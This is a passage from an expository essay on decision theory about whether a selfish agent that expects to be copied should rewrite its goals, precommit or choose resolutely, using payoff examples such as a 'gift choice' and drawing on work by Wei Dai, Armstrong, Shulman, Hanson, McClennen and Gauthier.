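# Should a selfish agent change its goals before it is copied?

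## The problem: a selfish agent that expects to be copied

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In its standard cases, the agent that makes a choice is the same one that later lives with the outcome. Duplication complicates this. Suppose that a machine builds a perfect duplicate of a person, or that someone starts a second instance of a running program with its memory intact. There are now two agents with the same character and goals, and both remember being the single agent that existed before. The agent before duplication is the *original*, and the agents that exist afterwards, including the one that wakes up in the old body, are its *copies*, or successors.

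Being copied causes little trouble for many goals. An agent that only wants to cure a disease can expect both copies to keep pursuing that goal. But suppose the agent is selfish, meaning that it cares only about its own good. If it regards both copies as its own future, it has reason, before the copying, to hope that they will help each other. Once they exist, though, each copy will want only its own good and will help the other only when doing so benefits itself. The original can foresee this. Should it change its goals before it is copied?

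Philosophers have long studied related failures in choices over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes situations and preference structures that lead people to make a series of decisions that serve their own lasting concerns very badly. Copying complicates this because two agents living at the same time make the later decisions.

### The gift choice

Wei Dai (2011), who devised the updateless decision theory described below, gave a simple version of the problem in a comment on his forum essay *Where do selfish values come from?* An agent is about to be copied. Afterwards one copy, the chooser, can either take 1 unit of pleasure for itself or give 2 units to the other copy, which has no choice to make.

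| | Chooser gets | Other copy gets | Average per successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Give | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An original that cares equally about both successors values "give" at an average of 1 per successor and "take" at 1/2, so it hopes that the chooser will give. (Adding the amounts instead of averaging them produces the same ranking, 2 to 1.) The chooser is selfish and compares only the amounts in the first column, so it takes, because taking is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0. This is not a mistake, at least by its own standard. It remembers the original's reasoning and agrees that the pair would do better if it gave.

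The original and the chooser can disagree even if the original doesn't care equally about the two copies. Let *w* be the share of its concern that the original gives to the chooser, which leaves 1 − *w* for the other copy. "Take" is then worth *w* to the original and "give" is worth 2(1 − *w*), so the original prefers "give" whenever *w* is below 2/3, even if it cares almost twice as much about the chooser as about the other copy. The chooser cares only about itself, so its *w* is 1 and it prefers "take".

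A comment on a later essay by the same author, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), compares such disagreements to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person plans to wait for a larger reward but impatiently takes a smaller one once it is close. The disagreeing selves in hyperbolic discounting exist at different times, whereas copies can disagree while existing at the same time.

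### How identical agents can want different things

Even perfect duplicates can disagree. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they take opposite sides, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. A selfish agent's goal, which Armstrong phrases as "everything to me!", also contains a pronoun. Two copies who share that goal rank the possible states of the world differently, because each wants the gain for herself.

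A file offset, mentioned in one of the replies to Wei Dai's essay, is a simpler example of the same thing. It is a number that marks a position in stored data. The same number marks different data when it is moved to a machine with different files.

The original also says "me", and on one reading its "me" covers more. In the discussion under *Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds*, a forum essay on what a copied person should expect to experience, commenters imagine someone who makes a million copies of himself, each of whom wakes up holding a ticket in the same lottery, which nobody else has entered. Before the copying he can correctly say "I will win" if "I" includes everyone descended from him. No single copy can say it with the same confidence, because a copy's "I" covers only that copy and any later descendants. On this reading, the wording of the selfish agent's goal, "as much pleasure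 for me as possible", stays the same when the agent splits, but what "me" refers to shrinks from two agents to one.

A *selfish preference* is a preference for the good of "me", and "me" refers to a different agent for each copy, even when the wording is the same. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexical, so many writers on copying call such preferences indexical values. Twelve years after the gift choice, Wei Dai still listed what to do about these values as an open problem in decision theory, because humans seem to have them.

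Whether the gift choice causes trouble depends on how selfishness works inside the agent, and Wei Dai's 2011 essay lists three designs.

- The agent's utility function, the numerical score it gives to outcomes, may depend on its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that seeks reward in its own stream of input, is built this way, and this is the egoist for whom he framed the gift choice. Each copy has its own stream, so the copies' interests separate.
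- The utility function may instead be fixed and about the world, with a detailed description of the favoured individual written into it. Duplicating this agent creates no conflict of goals. Whoever the description picks out, both copies carry the same description and want the same thing.
- Or the agent may begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made that observation too. Two fresh copies who have seen exactly the same things still care about each other. When one of them learns that it is the chooser, its concern for the other ends.

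The news "you are the chooser" is *self-locating information*. Such information is about who, where or when an agent is, and adds nothing to the agent's picture of what the world is like. The original already knew that one copy would choose and the other would wait. It could not have known which of the two it would later call "me", if there was anything to know.

### Goals that count the copies

To prevent the conflict, the original might look for a goal that refers to the same thing whichever copy holds it. A goal is *copy-inclusive* if it counts all the copies, and such goals differ in what else they count.

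A *lineage-wide goal* gives weight to the good of every copy descended from the original, and to nobody else. Armstrong describes an agent with such a goal who would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella get it, but does not mind whether she or her duplicate eats it. An *impersonal goal* ranks states of the world without reference to who or where the agent is. Two examples are the total pleasure of everyone alive and the number of paperclips in existence. Armstrong uses the paperclip example for an agent to whom its own life and pleasure are secondary.

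In the gift choice, an agent with a lineage-wide goal and an agent that wants to maximize total pleasure would both give, because giving produces 2 units of pleasure instead of 1. If the 2 units would go to a stranger, the agent with the lineage-wide goal would take its 1 unit, since it doesn't value the stranger's pleasure, while the agent that wants to maximize total pleasure would still give. The agent that wants paperclips has no preference in either case unless someone's pleasure affects the supply of paperclips.

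### Causes, evidence and policies

An agent's goal determines its choice only when combined with a rule for evaluating acts. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent evaluates an act by what it causes, and under *evidential decision theory*, by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act. In Wei Dai's version of the gift choice, both rules lead a selfish agent to take, because it ends up with 1 if it takes and 0 if it gives.

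They disagree once both copies have the choice. Suppose the copies are in separate rooms, and each can either take 1 unit or give 2 to the other. Each gets 1 if both take and 2 if both give. If only one takes, it gets 3, its own unit plus the gift, and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal.

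Perfect copies in identical rooms, however, will decide alike. Their decisions are *linked*, meaning that some combinations, such as one giving and the other taking, cannot occur. Armstrong points out that the two theories treat this fact in opposite ways. A causal decision theorist ignores the other copy's decision because she does not cause it. Taking adds 1 unit to her own score whatever the other copy does, so she takes. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she gives, her copy will have given too and she will get 2 units, whereas if she takes, she will get only 1. She therefore gives, even if she doesn't care about the other copy at all. *Can you control the past* describes a similar case, in which the authorities duplicate a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and then send the two copies far apart.

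Linked decisions can therefore lead selfish copies to cooperate when both have something to decide. They do not help in the original gift choice once the chooser knows its role, because the other copy has no decision to link to the chooser's, and a chooser who gives gets nothing back. This makes Wei Dai's one-sided version the harder test, and it is why the argument about it quickly turns to the agent's goals.

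Under *updateless choice*, an agent follows the policy that was best before it had observed anything, whatever it then observes. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes the attitude as "You're all your copies at once". In the gift choice, the policy "if I turn out to be the chooser, give" was worth 1 per successor from the original's standpoint, against 1/2 for taking. A copy that keeps that valuation gives, even after learning that it is the one who bears the loss.

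This result depends on the valuation staying fixed. Wei Dai himself observes that updateless decision theory assumes the agent has no indexical values. The theory's utility function scores whole courses of events and has no term for "me". An agent that is selfish in the pronoun sense has to translate its goal into that form before it can apply the theory, and it can do so in more than one way.

### Whom the original cares about

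The gift choice assumes that the original cares about more than one successor, which a selfish agent could reject. By the arithmetic above, more than a third of its concern must go to the copy that does not choose. An original that saw only the chooser as its future self would want the chooser to take the 1 unit, and the chooser would do so.

Some people do have the wider concern. Holden Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death* that if someone made many copies of him, he would care about them a lot, as he normally does about his future selves. Armstrong argues that even a selfish agent has to value a sufficiently close future version of itself, since otherwise one could not say that it makes decisions or is an agent at all. This partly supports the claim that a selfish agent must have the wider concern, but it covers only one successor. Concern for a second successor existing at the same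 time requires a further step, which only some theories of personal identity allow.

### Rewrite, commit or keep

Under this assumption, the original has a reason to influence the chooser before the chooser exists. Wei Dai concluded that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent. This is *self-modification*, in which an agent deliberately changes its own goals or decision procedure. In the gift choice, to *rewrite* is to replace the selfish goal with a copy-inclusive one before the copying, so that both copies inherit the new goal. The chooser then gives because it wants to.

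An original that prefers to *commit* keeps its selfish goal and fixes the later choice in advance. *Precommitment* is a step taken now that settles a later choice, either through outside enforcement or through a change within the agent. Armstrong's examples include money in escrow, a public promise and the sailor who ties himself to the mast before he hears the sirens. He adds that an agent with access to its own decision algorithm could rewire it directly. Suppose the original arranges a penalty of 1.5 units for a chooser who takes. The chooser then ends up with −0.5 if it takes and 0 if it gives, so even a perfectly selfish copy gives. An agent might also do without the penalty through *resolute choice*, which means carrying out an earlier plan because it was the best plan when adopted, even if one would now prefer to depart from it. A resolute chooser hands over the 2 units even though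 it still wishes, for its own sake, that it could have the 1.

The remaining response is to keep the selfish goal unrestrained and accept that the chooser will take. One reason to do so is doubt that an agent has to agree with its earlier self. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* questions whether rationality requires consistency over time, and appeals to Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view, on which a person at different times is not in principle one unified decision-maker. Another reason is *goal preservation*: a goal-directed agent tends to protect its present goals from change because changed goals would serve them less well. How this applies to the original is disputed, since the goal it would protect could be the words "my own good" or the good of the two agents those words now refer to.

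## The case for rewriting the goals before the copying

The case for rewriting is that an agent can sometimes get more of what it wants now by wanting something else later, even though replacing a goal usually means serving the old one worse. For example, an original that wants helpful successors can change its own goal before it is copied, so that its successors will want to help.

This idea is older than the debate about copies. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, considers cases where a person's preferences, beliefs or intentions themselves affect how other people choose, so that wanting something can make it harder for her to get it. Elsewhere MacIntosh argues that it is rational to change one's preferences if the change would bring about what one originally wanted.

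Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied the idea to copying a year before Wei Dai posed the gift choice. The paper discusses whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would reproduce the behaviour of human brains and be as easy to copy as other software. Shulman imagines an emulation who cares about her copy-descendants (copies made from her) but not her copy-siblings (copies made from the same ancestor as her). If she makes two copies, B and C, they inherit her indifference to siblings, so neither cares about the other. But she cares about both, and Shulman expects her preferences to be best satisfied if B and C care equally about one another. She would therefore want to change their preferences, even if she doesn't care about her own siblings.

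Wei Dai drew a similar conclusion from the gift choice, but he didn't say in *Where do selfish values come from?* what other kind of agent the egoist should become. In 2023 he wrote more broadly that people who reason causally and have indexical values would have an incentive to give up both as soon as they could modify themselves. He added that he wasn't sure what else followed.

In his 2014 version of the argument, Armstrong says more about what the new goal should be. He considers an agent that uses causal decision theory and values all future versions of itself, but no other copies. Before duplication, this agent wants its duplicates to cooperate and value each other equally, because that gives it the highest expected utility. If the duplicates inherit its goal unchanged, he argues, causal reasoning guarantees rivalry between them, probably to the detriment of them all. So the agent wants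 its successors to have different selfish values from its own, to preserve its own values overall. Rivalry isn't actually guaranteed, since selfish copies can work together whenever helping benefits each of them, but the argument only needs some cases like the gift choice, where helping doesn't benefit the helper.

### Why the original's own ranking is the best goal to pass on

Suppose there are *n* successors, and let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be the welfare of successor *i* in outcome *x*. The original ranks outcomes by a weighted sum:

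*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose one successor has to choose an act. If its goal is to maximise *V*, it picks an act with the highest expected *V* available. A successor with a different goal picks from the same acts, so it can match this result but can't beat it. By the original's standard, then, a successor that maximises *V* does at least as well as one with any other goal.

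In the gift choice with equal weights, the rewrite raises the average per successor from 1/2 to 1, so the original should give up as much as 1/2 unit on that scale to make the rewrite. If the original gives the chooser a share *w* of its concern, its gain from the gift is 2(1 − *w*) − *w*, or 2 − 3*w*. At *w* = 0.6 it would give up at most 0.2 for the rewrite, and at *w* = 2/3 it would give up nothing.

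A successor's goal can be too generous. Suppose the chooser can take 2 units for itself or give 1 to the other copy. A successor that cared only about the other copy would give, for an average of 1/2, while a successor with the original's ranking would take, for an average of 1.

The proof assumes that the successor reasons well, that its goal affects the outcome only through its own choices, and that no other successor is making choices. Suppose two copies have to meet without communicating, either at a library, where each would get 2 units, or at a café, where each would get 1. They get nothing if they miss each other. Both copies maximise *V*, but if each expects the other at the café, both go to the café. Copies with an irrational fondness for libraries would have done better. When several copies share a goal, none can improve on the best combination of acts by acting differently, but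 they still have to find that combination. Identical copies that treat their decisions as linked will find it here, because they consider only the outcomes in which both go to the same place.

In the version of the gift choice where both copies can give, the shared goal is enough to make even causal reasoners give. Giving adds 2 units to the total and taking adds 1, whatever the other copy does, so each copy gives without needing to consider whether their decisions are linked. Armstrong lists a goal that values all copies equally as one of three remedies for his causal agent. The others are precommitment and updateless decision theory, and he doesn't argue that rewriting is better than either.

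### Why the original has to act first

The original can make one change that reaches both copies, which nobody can do after the copying. Suppose a copy has woken up, still selfish, and can rewrite only itself. It doesn't yet know whether it is the chooser, and it gives each role a probability of 1/2. The table shows how much pleasure it should expect for itself.

| | Other copy rewrites itself | Other copy stays selfish |
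|---|---|---|
| This copy rewrites itself | 1 | 0 |
| This copy stays selfish | 3/2 | 1/2 |

If both copies stay selfish, each has a 1/2 chance of taking 1 unit. If both rewrite their goals, each has a 1/2 chance of receiving 2. If only one rewrites, it gives its unit away when it is the chooser and receives nothing when it isn't. Rewriting lowers a copy's expected payoff by 1/2 whatever the other does, yet each copy prefers both rewriting to neither rewriting. The decision to rewrite is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, and a causal reasoner keeps its selfish goal. A copy that regards the two decisions as linked compares an expected 1 unit if both rewrite with 1/2 if neither does, so it rewrites.

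Once a copy knows that it is the chooser, that reason is gone too. It would lose 1 unit by rewriting itself and gain nothing. The other copy would now give up to 2 units to have the chooser rewritten, but it can't change the chooser's goals.

The deadline for changing goals may even fall before the copying. If the machine builds the duplicate from a scan it took last week, a change the original makes today won't make the duplicate any less selfish.

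### Unequal concern

Shulman's argument is about an original that cares equally about B and C. An original might instead give 0.7 of its concern to the successor that wakes in its old body and 0.3 to the other. If a coin toss will decide which successor becomes the chooser, the goal they both inherit determines how much value the original can expect by its own ranking.

| Goal that both copies inherit | Expected value to the original |
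|---|---|
| "My own good" | 0.50 |
| "0.7 for me, 0.3 for the other" | 0.50 |
| Equal concern for both | 1.00 |
| "0.7 for the one in the old body, 0.3 for the other" | 1.05 |

Rewriting the goal as "0.7 for me, 0.3 for the other" uses the right numbers but doesn't help, because each copy reads "me" as itself and takes. If the goal instead says "0.7 for the one in the old body", the copy in the old body takes and the other copy gives, which is what the original wants. Equal concern for both copies does nearly as well, because the original doesn't know which copy will choose. If it knew that the copy in the old body would choose, it would prefer "take", by 0.7 to 0.6, and a rewrite to equal concern would leave it worse off.

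The new goal can therefore value some copies more than others, but it has to identify them in a way that stays the same whoever holds the goal. Similarly, Wei Dai says that the utility function in updateless decision theory can value some copies more than others, as long as it is fixed for all time and does not change with what the agent observes.

The instrumental argument supports freezing the agent's current values, but not returning to earlier, less selfish ones. One of the designs in *Where do selfish values come from?* is an AI whose concern narrows with each observation. It would judge by its current values and freeze them as they are. A human in the same position might decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and return to earlier values, and someone who returned to their values from before the first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Wei Dai doesn't choose between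 the two options. But strangers have no weight in *V*, so the original gains nothing by its current values if its successors care about them.

### Copies that lose the new goal

Suppose both copies can give, but only one keeps the new goal. The selfish copy then gets 3 units and the other gets none. That total of 3 compares with 2 if both are selfish and 4 if both keep the new goal. So an original that cares equally about both copies still gains from the rewrite, even if it lasts in only one of them.

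Misplaced trust can turn this gain into a loss. Suppose one copy holds a tool worth 2 units to it. The other copy could use the tool to produce 1 unit for itself and 3 for the lender, or it could sell the tool and keep 1.5. A selfish borrower would sell, so lending to it lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, while lending to a borrower that has kept the shared goal raises the total to 4. A lender that maximises the total should lend the tool only if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that the borrower has kept the goal. If the copies deal with each other repeatedly, selfish copies would also collect resources from the others and could use them to make more selfish copies.

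Shulman suggests ways to control drifting values. Someone could check the copies' loyalties with psychological tests and staged situations, or by inspecting their software directly. The copies could also agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state, before their values had changed. But a selfish original cares about its successors' welfare, and might not want them deleted after only an hour. Shulman answers that people who think psychological similarity is what matters in survival might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night out.

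The economist Robin Hanson questions whether all this is worth the effort. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he doubts that a large mind keeps its values in something like a small file that its owner could copy and check separately. Parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. Replacing every copy with a fresh one from a single source has another drawback, because copies that have specialised in different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the best all-round copy may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also points out that creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly, as the copies at the café do.

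Hanson disputes the prediction that groups of emulations would grow until they encompassed a civilisation, but he accepts that copies with the same training would agree on values more easily. His objections are weak against a rewrite that has to last for only one decision between two copies, though they matter more for a lineage of thousands that lives for years. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman hopes for, partly because copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. If so, the original should give up no more for a rewrite than the rewrite adds to those arrangements, which may be much less than 1/2 unit.

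### Threats

A shared goal also gives outsiders a new way to extort the copies. Suppose a kidnapper holds one copy and demands 1 unit from the other, threatening to take 3 units from the captive. A selfish copy refuses because it doesn't care what the captive loses, and a kidnapper who can predict this has no reason to make the threat. A copy that values both of them gives up 1 unit to prevent the loss of 3. If the kidnapper makes the threat only because he expects the copy to comply, rewriting the goals has reduced the copies' total by 1 unit, as much as it adds in the gift choice. An original that expected more such threats than gift choices would do better to leave its successors selfish.

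The proof doesn't cover this case, because the goal now affects the outcome through the kidnapper's expectations as well as the copy's choices. MacIntosh's situations have the same structure, except that changing one's preferences makes other people more helpful. How serious the problem is depends on the kidnapper. If he would hurt the captive whether or not he expected payment, the copy with the shared goal saves the lineage 2 units by paying, so the rewrite is worthwhile.

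### The 2009 exchange on binding one's copies

Wei Dai argued for binding one's copies two years before he posed the gift choice. In the discussion of *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a 2009 forum essay about gambling for extremely long lives, one commenter said he saw no special reason to cooperate with a copy of himself. He reasoned that whatever led him to cooperate would also lead a similar enough copy to cooperate, but if their experiences had made them too different for that, the copy would matter no more to him than a random human.

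Wei Dai asked him to consider the agent's position before the copying. If you know that your future copies will have to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, wouldn't you prefer that they cooperate, and modify yourself so that they would, however far they had diverged?

The commenter accepted the preference but objected to the modification. He said his future selves would presumably know more than he did, and he would hate to be bound by what he had thought about cooties at the age of nine. He also doubted that anyone could make such a change stick. He said that deciding to diet is already an attempt to bind one's future self, and that talk of "self-modification" just assumes that some future invention will cure weakness of will. Wei Dai replied that programs can already rewrite their own code, and that minds able to make the change stick would have an advantage because their copies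 would cooperate better.

Wei Dai answered that the copies' preferences would change because of a quirk in human decision-making, not because they had learned something. Humans evolved without mind copying, so they mostly choose by valuing the experiences they themselves expect to have. The gift choice supports his answer, since the chooser learns nothing new about what the gift would do. Rewriting the goals also lets the chooser act on new knowledge, which a fixed instruction to give would not. A chooser with the shared goal would withhold the gift if it discovered that the gift would harm the other copy.

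The commenter made a better argument in the same discussion, when someone told him he would come to regret defecting. He replied that before the copying he wants to maximise utility over all the copies, because he doesn't know which one he will wake up as. Afterwards each copy knows which one it is and wants the most for itself. He compared this to designing a feudal society and then living in it. A designer who doesn't know his future rank will give the peasants as many privileges as the economy can support, since he will probably be one. If he then wakes up as an aristocrat, he will raise taxes as far as he can, without being inconsistent.

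He is right that neither the designer nor the aristocrat has made a mistake. But a designer who can foresee the aristocrat's behaviour has good reason to make it hard for aristocrats to raise taxes. The argument for rewriting requires only that the original can predict what the copy will do, dislikes it, and can prevent it without giving up too much. The selfish copy need not be irrational. The comparison does more to weaken the claim that a copy that still has its selfish goal ought to honour the original's wishes, but the case for rewriting doesn't depend on that claim.

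### Are selfish goals unstable in general?

Armstrong concludes from his causal agent that many non-indexical goals are stable under self-modification, while most selfish and indexical ones are not. A goal is stable in this sense if an agent that has it, and is able to change it, would choose not to. If this is right, the gift choice is one example of a general weakness in selfish goals.

Armstrong argues for only part of this. The causal agent shows that one combination of a selfish goal and a decision rule is unstable when copying is possible. He also says that a selfish goal which discounts the future is stable if and only if the discounting is exponential. (This assumes that the discount depends only on the length of the wait.) Suppose a hyperbolic discounter must choose between 2 units on day 10 and 3 units on day 11, and she divides each reward by 1 plus the number of days she has to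 wait. On day 0 the rewards are worth about 0.18 and 0.25 to her, so she plans to wait for the 3 units. On day 10 they are worth 2 and 1.5, so she takes the 2 units instead. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward by the same proportion, so her ranking would never change. But Armstrong gives no proof that covers selfish goals in general, and no way of counting them that would give "most" a definite meaning.

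Stability depends on the decision rule as well as the goal. By Armstrong's own account, the goal that is unstable in a causal reasoner causes no trouble for an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). In *I feel like MIRI perhaps mispositioned FDT (their variant of UDT)*, a 2023 exchange about a research institute's version of UDT, Wei Dai wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with such values would want to change itself on reflection. Someone replied that impersonal, or non-indexical, values have the same problem if the agent updates on what it observes.

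A thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging shows why. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 1 paperclip. On heads, it gives the agent 100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 1 on tails. Before the toss, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the world would prefer to be the kind that hands it over, because the average gain is 49.5 paperclips. But if the agent updates on seeing tails, it expects only to lose 1 paperclip, so it refuses. Even a paperclip maximiser would therefore want to change itself before the toss. It would change its decision rule but keep its goal, and its copies would still want the same thing, even if both update. Armstrong's contrast is therefore sound for copying, but it doesn't show that impersonal goals are stable under every decision rule.

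Stability is also a poor guide to which goals are worth having. Armstrong mentions an agent that counts only its present-moment self as "me" and places no value on its successors, so it has no reason to rewrite them. It would soon die, which by its own standard would not be a problem.

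## The case for commitment or resolute choice instead

An agent that can keep to a good plan may not need to change its goals. In the gift choice, the original already knows what it would like the chooser to do. If the chooser will do it because that was the plan, a new goal adds nothing to the outcome. It could also have unwanted effects elsewhere, because it would shape everything the copies do for as long as they have it. A plan to give can cover a single choice and leave the copies otherwise as selfish as before.

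Some problems require an agent to keep to a plan, whatever its goals are. For example, a kidnapper who holds one copy to extort the other has nothing to gain from the threat if he can see that the other copy will keep to a plan of never paying. So even an original that changed its goals would want its copies to be able to keep to a plan. If they can do that, they may not need the new goals.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

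The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, an alternative to myopic and sophisticated choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He took the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice from an article by the economist Robert Strotz, who was mostly concerned with people who overvalue consumption in the near future.

Adding one more option to the gift choice separates the three. Suppose that before the copying, the experimenter offers the original a settlement in which each copy gets 3/4 of a unit and there is no gift choice. The original cares equally about both copies, so it ranks giving first (an average of 1), the settlement second (3/4) and taking last (1/2).

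| Type of agent | What it does | Chooser gets | Other copy gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Declines the settlement, then takes | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts the settlement | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Resolute | Declines the settlement, then gives | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic agent declines because it plans to give, without considering whether the chooser will stick to the plan. The sophisticated agent foresees that the chooser will take, so it rules out "decline and then give" and picks the better of the two remaining options. The resolute agent makes the same plan as the myopic one and carries it out.

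A sophisticated agent can do better than 3/4 by declining the settlement and precommitting instead, provided that arranging a penalty for taking uses up less than 1/4 of a unit per successor. Resolute choice would produce the same gift without that loss.

McClennen describes the differences between these agents with three conditions on planning, which Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out as follows.

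- *Dynamic consistency*: if a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it is still acceptable when the agent gets there.
- *Normal and extensive form coincidence*: an agent should aim for the same outcome whether it can reach that outcome in one choice or needs several.
- *Separability*: at each point, an agent should judge the rest of its plan as if it were facing the remaining options for the first time.

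The myopic agent violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent violates the coincidence condition, since it would pick the gift if it could decide everything at once but accepts the settlement when it chooses step by step. The resolute agent violates separability, because it doesn't take, although a selfish chooser with no past would.

McClennen proved that plans satisfy all three conditions only when preferences meet the standard requirements of decision theory, including stability over time. This suggests that rewriting the goal lets the chooser satisfy separability and still do what the original wanted, because a chooser with a copy-inclusive goal would give even if it had no past. An original that keeps its selfish goal has to violate one of the conditions.

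The pragmatic argument for giving up separability rather than one of the others is that resolute agents get better results. Verbeek doubts that results can decide the matter. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who argues that finding the correct procedure for making choices is a theoretical question. If we choose a procedure because it succeeds, we already rely on a procedure for making choices, which is what we were trying to justify. Verbeek concludes that each of the three ways of planning can be acceptable in some circumstances.

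In the copying case, the original ranks resolute choice first and myopic choice last, while the chooser ranks the options in the reverse order because it gets 1 unit from myopic choice, 3/4 from the settlement and nothing from resolute choice. The pragmatic argument therefore persuades only someone who already judges success from the original's point of view.

### From plans to policies

Updateless choice extends the same idea to whole policies. A *policy* assigns an act to every situation in which the agent might have to choose. The forum essay *SUDT*, whose title stands for "simple updateless decision theory", gives a compact definition. Let *P*(*ω*) be the probability that the agent gives to a possible world *ω* before it observes anything, let *o*(*ω*, *π*) be the outcome of following policy *π* in that world, and let *u* be the agent's utility function. The agent should choose the policy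 that maximises the sum, over all possible worlds, of

*P*(*ω*) × *u*(*o*(*ω*, *π*))

In the gift choice, a coin toss makes either the first or the second copy the chooser, so there are two possible worlds. A copy has to decide only if it hears "you are the chooser", so the only policies are to give or to take on hearing this. If *u* is the average welfare of the successors, giving scores higher than taking in the formula, and nothing in the formula changes when a copy hears that it is the chooser.

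A resolute agent carries out a plan it actually made, whereas an updateless agent does what it would have planned, even if the question never came up. Updateless choice therefore covers many more cases, and is sometimes harder to accept. The first example in *SUDT* is a harsher version of the counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor's coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and the agent must choose whether to save or destroy the world it is in. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have saved the world only if it had predicted that the agent would choose destruction on heads. The policy of choosing destruction on heads has a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good outcome, so an updateless agent chooses destruction even when it can see that the coin landed heads.

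The chooser who gives away 2 units and gets nothing is in a milder version of this position. The policy was good, but it turned out badly for the agent that has to follow it.

### Four agents and three versions of the gift choice

An original may not always need commitment or resolute choice. Selfish copies that follow evidential decision theory can already be led to give to each other because their decisions are linked, depending on when they choose and what they know at the time.

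In the first version, both copies choose at once. In the second, only one copy gets to choose, decided by a fair coin toss. After the copying but before the toss, each copy tells the experimenter what to do if it wins, and the experimenter follows the winner's instructions. In the third, the toss has already happened, and the winning copy knows it won when it chooses.

| Agent | Both choose at once | Policies set before the toss | Chooser knows its role |
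|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish causal | Takes | Takes | Takes |
| Selfish evidential | Gives | Gives | Takes |
| Selfish resolute or updateless | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Copy-inclusive | Gives | Gives | Gives |

The selfish causal agent treats the other copy's decision as fixed, so it takes when both choose at once. When the copies set policies first, its policy affects its own payoff only if the coin picks it, so "take" adds an expected 1/2 and "give" adds nothing. Once it knows it is the chooser, taking gets it 1 and giving gets it 0. It would have acted differently if the original had set one policy for both copies before the copying, because that single act would have caused both to give.

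*The selfish evidential agent* expects the other copy to decide as it does, so it gives when both choose at once. It also gives in the second version, where it expects 1 unit if both copies have the policy of giving and 1/2 if both have the policy of taking. In the third version, the other copy has no decision to make. Giving would still be evidence that the other copy would have given in its place, but that hypothetical gift brings no one any pleasure. The agent therefore takes, because it gets 1 unit by taking and 0 by giving.

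*The selfish resolute or updateless agent* follows the plan that was best for the original, which cared equally about both successors, even after learning its role. In the first version, giving is worth an average of 2, compared with 1 for not giving. In the other two, it is worth 1, compared with 1/2.

*The copy-inclusive agent* gives even if it reasons causally, because giving adds more to the total than taking would. In the second version, it has only a 1/2 chance of being the chooser, which halves both expected amounts, but giving still adds more.

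The evidential agent's cooperation also depends on how similar the copies still are. Let *p* be the probability that the other copy gives if this one gives, and *q* the probability that the other gives if this one takes. In the first version, a selfish evidential agent expects 2*p* from giving and 1 + 2*q* from taking, so it gives only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1/2. Perfect copies meet this condition, since *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, but copies that have lived apart for ten years may not. The threshold is the same in the second version, where giving is worth *p* and taking is worth 1/2 + *q*. In the third version, similarity makes no difference, because the chooser always gets 0 from giving and 1 from taking.

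Correlation between the copies' choices can therefore replace a change of goals only until the copies learn their roles. If its successors follow evidential decision theory, the original doesn't need to change their goals as long as it can make them state their policies before then and have someone enforce those policies. If the successors will choose after learning their roles, the original needs them either to keep to plans even when doing so is worse for them, or to have different goals.

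### When one copy pays and another gains

The usual defence of keeping a plan is that the person who keeps it is better off for having made it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier develops this defence in detail, using an example adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if he believes that the farmer will return the help, and he is good at spotting insincerity. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about the neighbour. Once his own harvest is in, helping will only make him worse off.

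If the farmer decides each act by its future consequences, he knows he won't help. He then can't sincerely say he will, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that this is the wrong way to decide. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes available. A farmer who keeps his word can give a sincere assurance and get help with his harvest, so he has sufficient reason to keep it.

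Gauthier thinks an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment. The farmer's commitment meets this condition, because harvesting together is better for him than harvesting alone. So does the commitment to drink in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where someone gets a million dollars tonight for sincerely intending to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day. She is better off with both the money and the illness than with neither.

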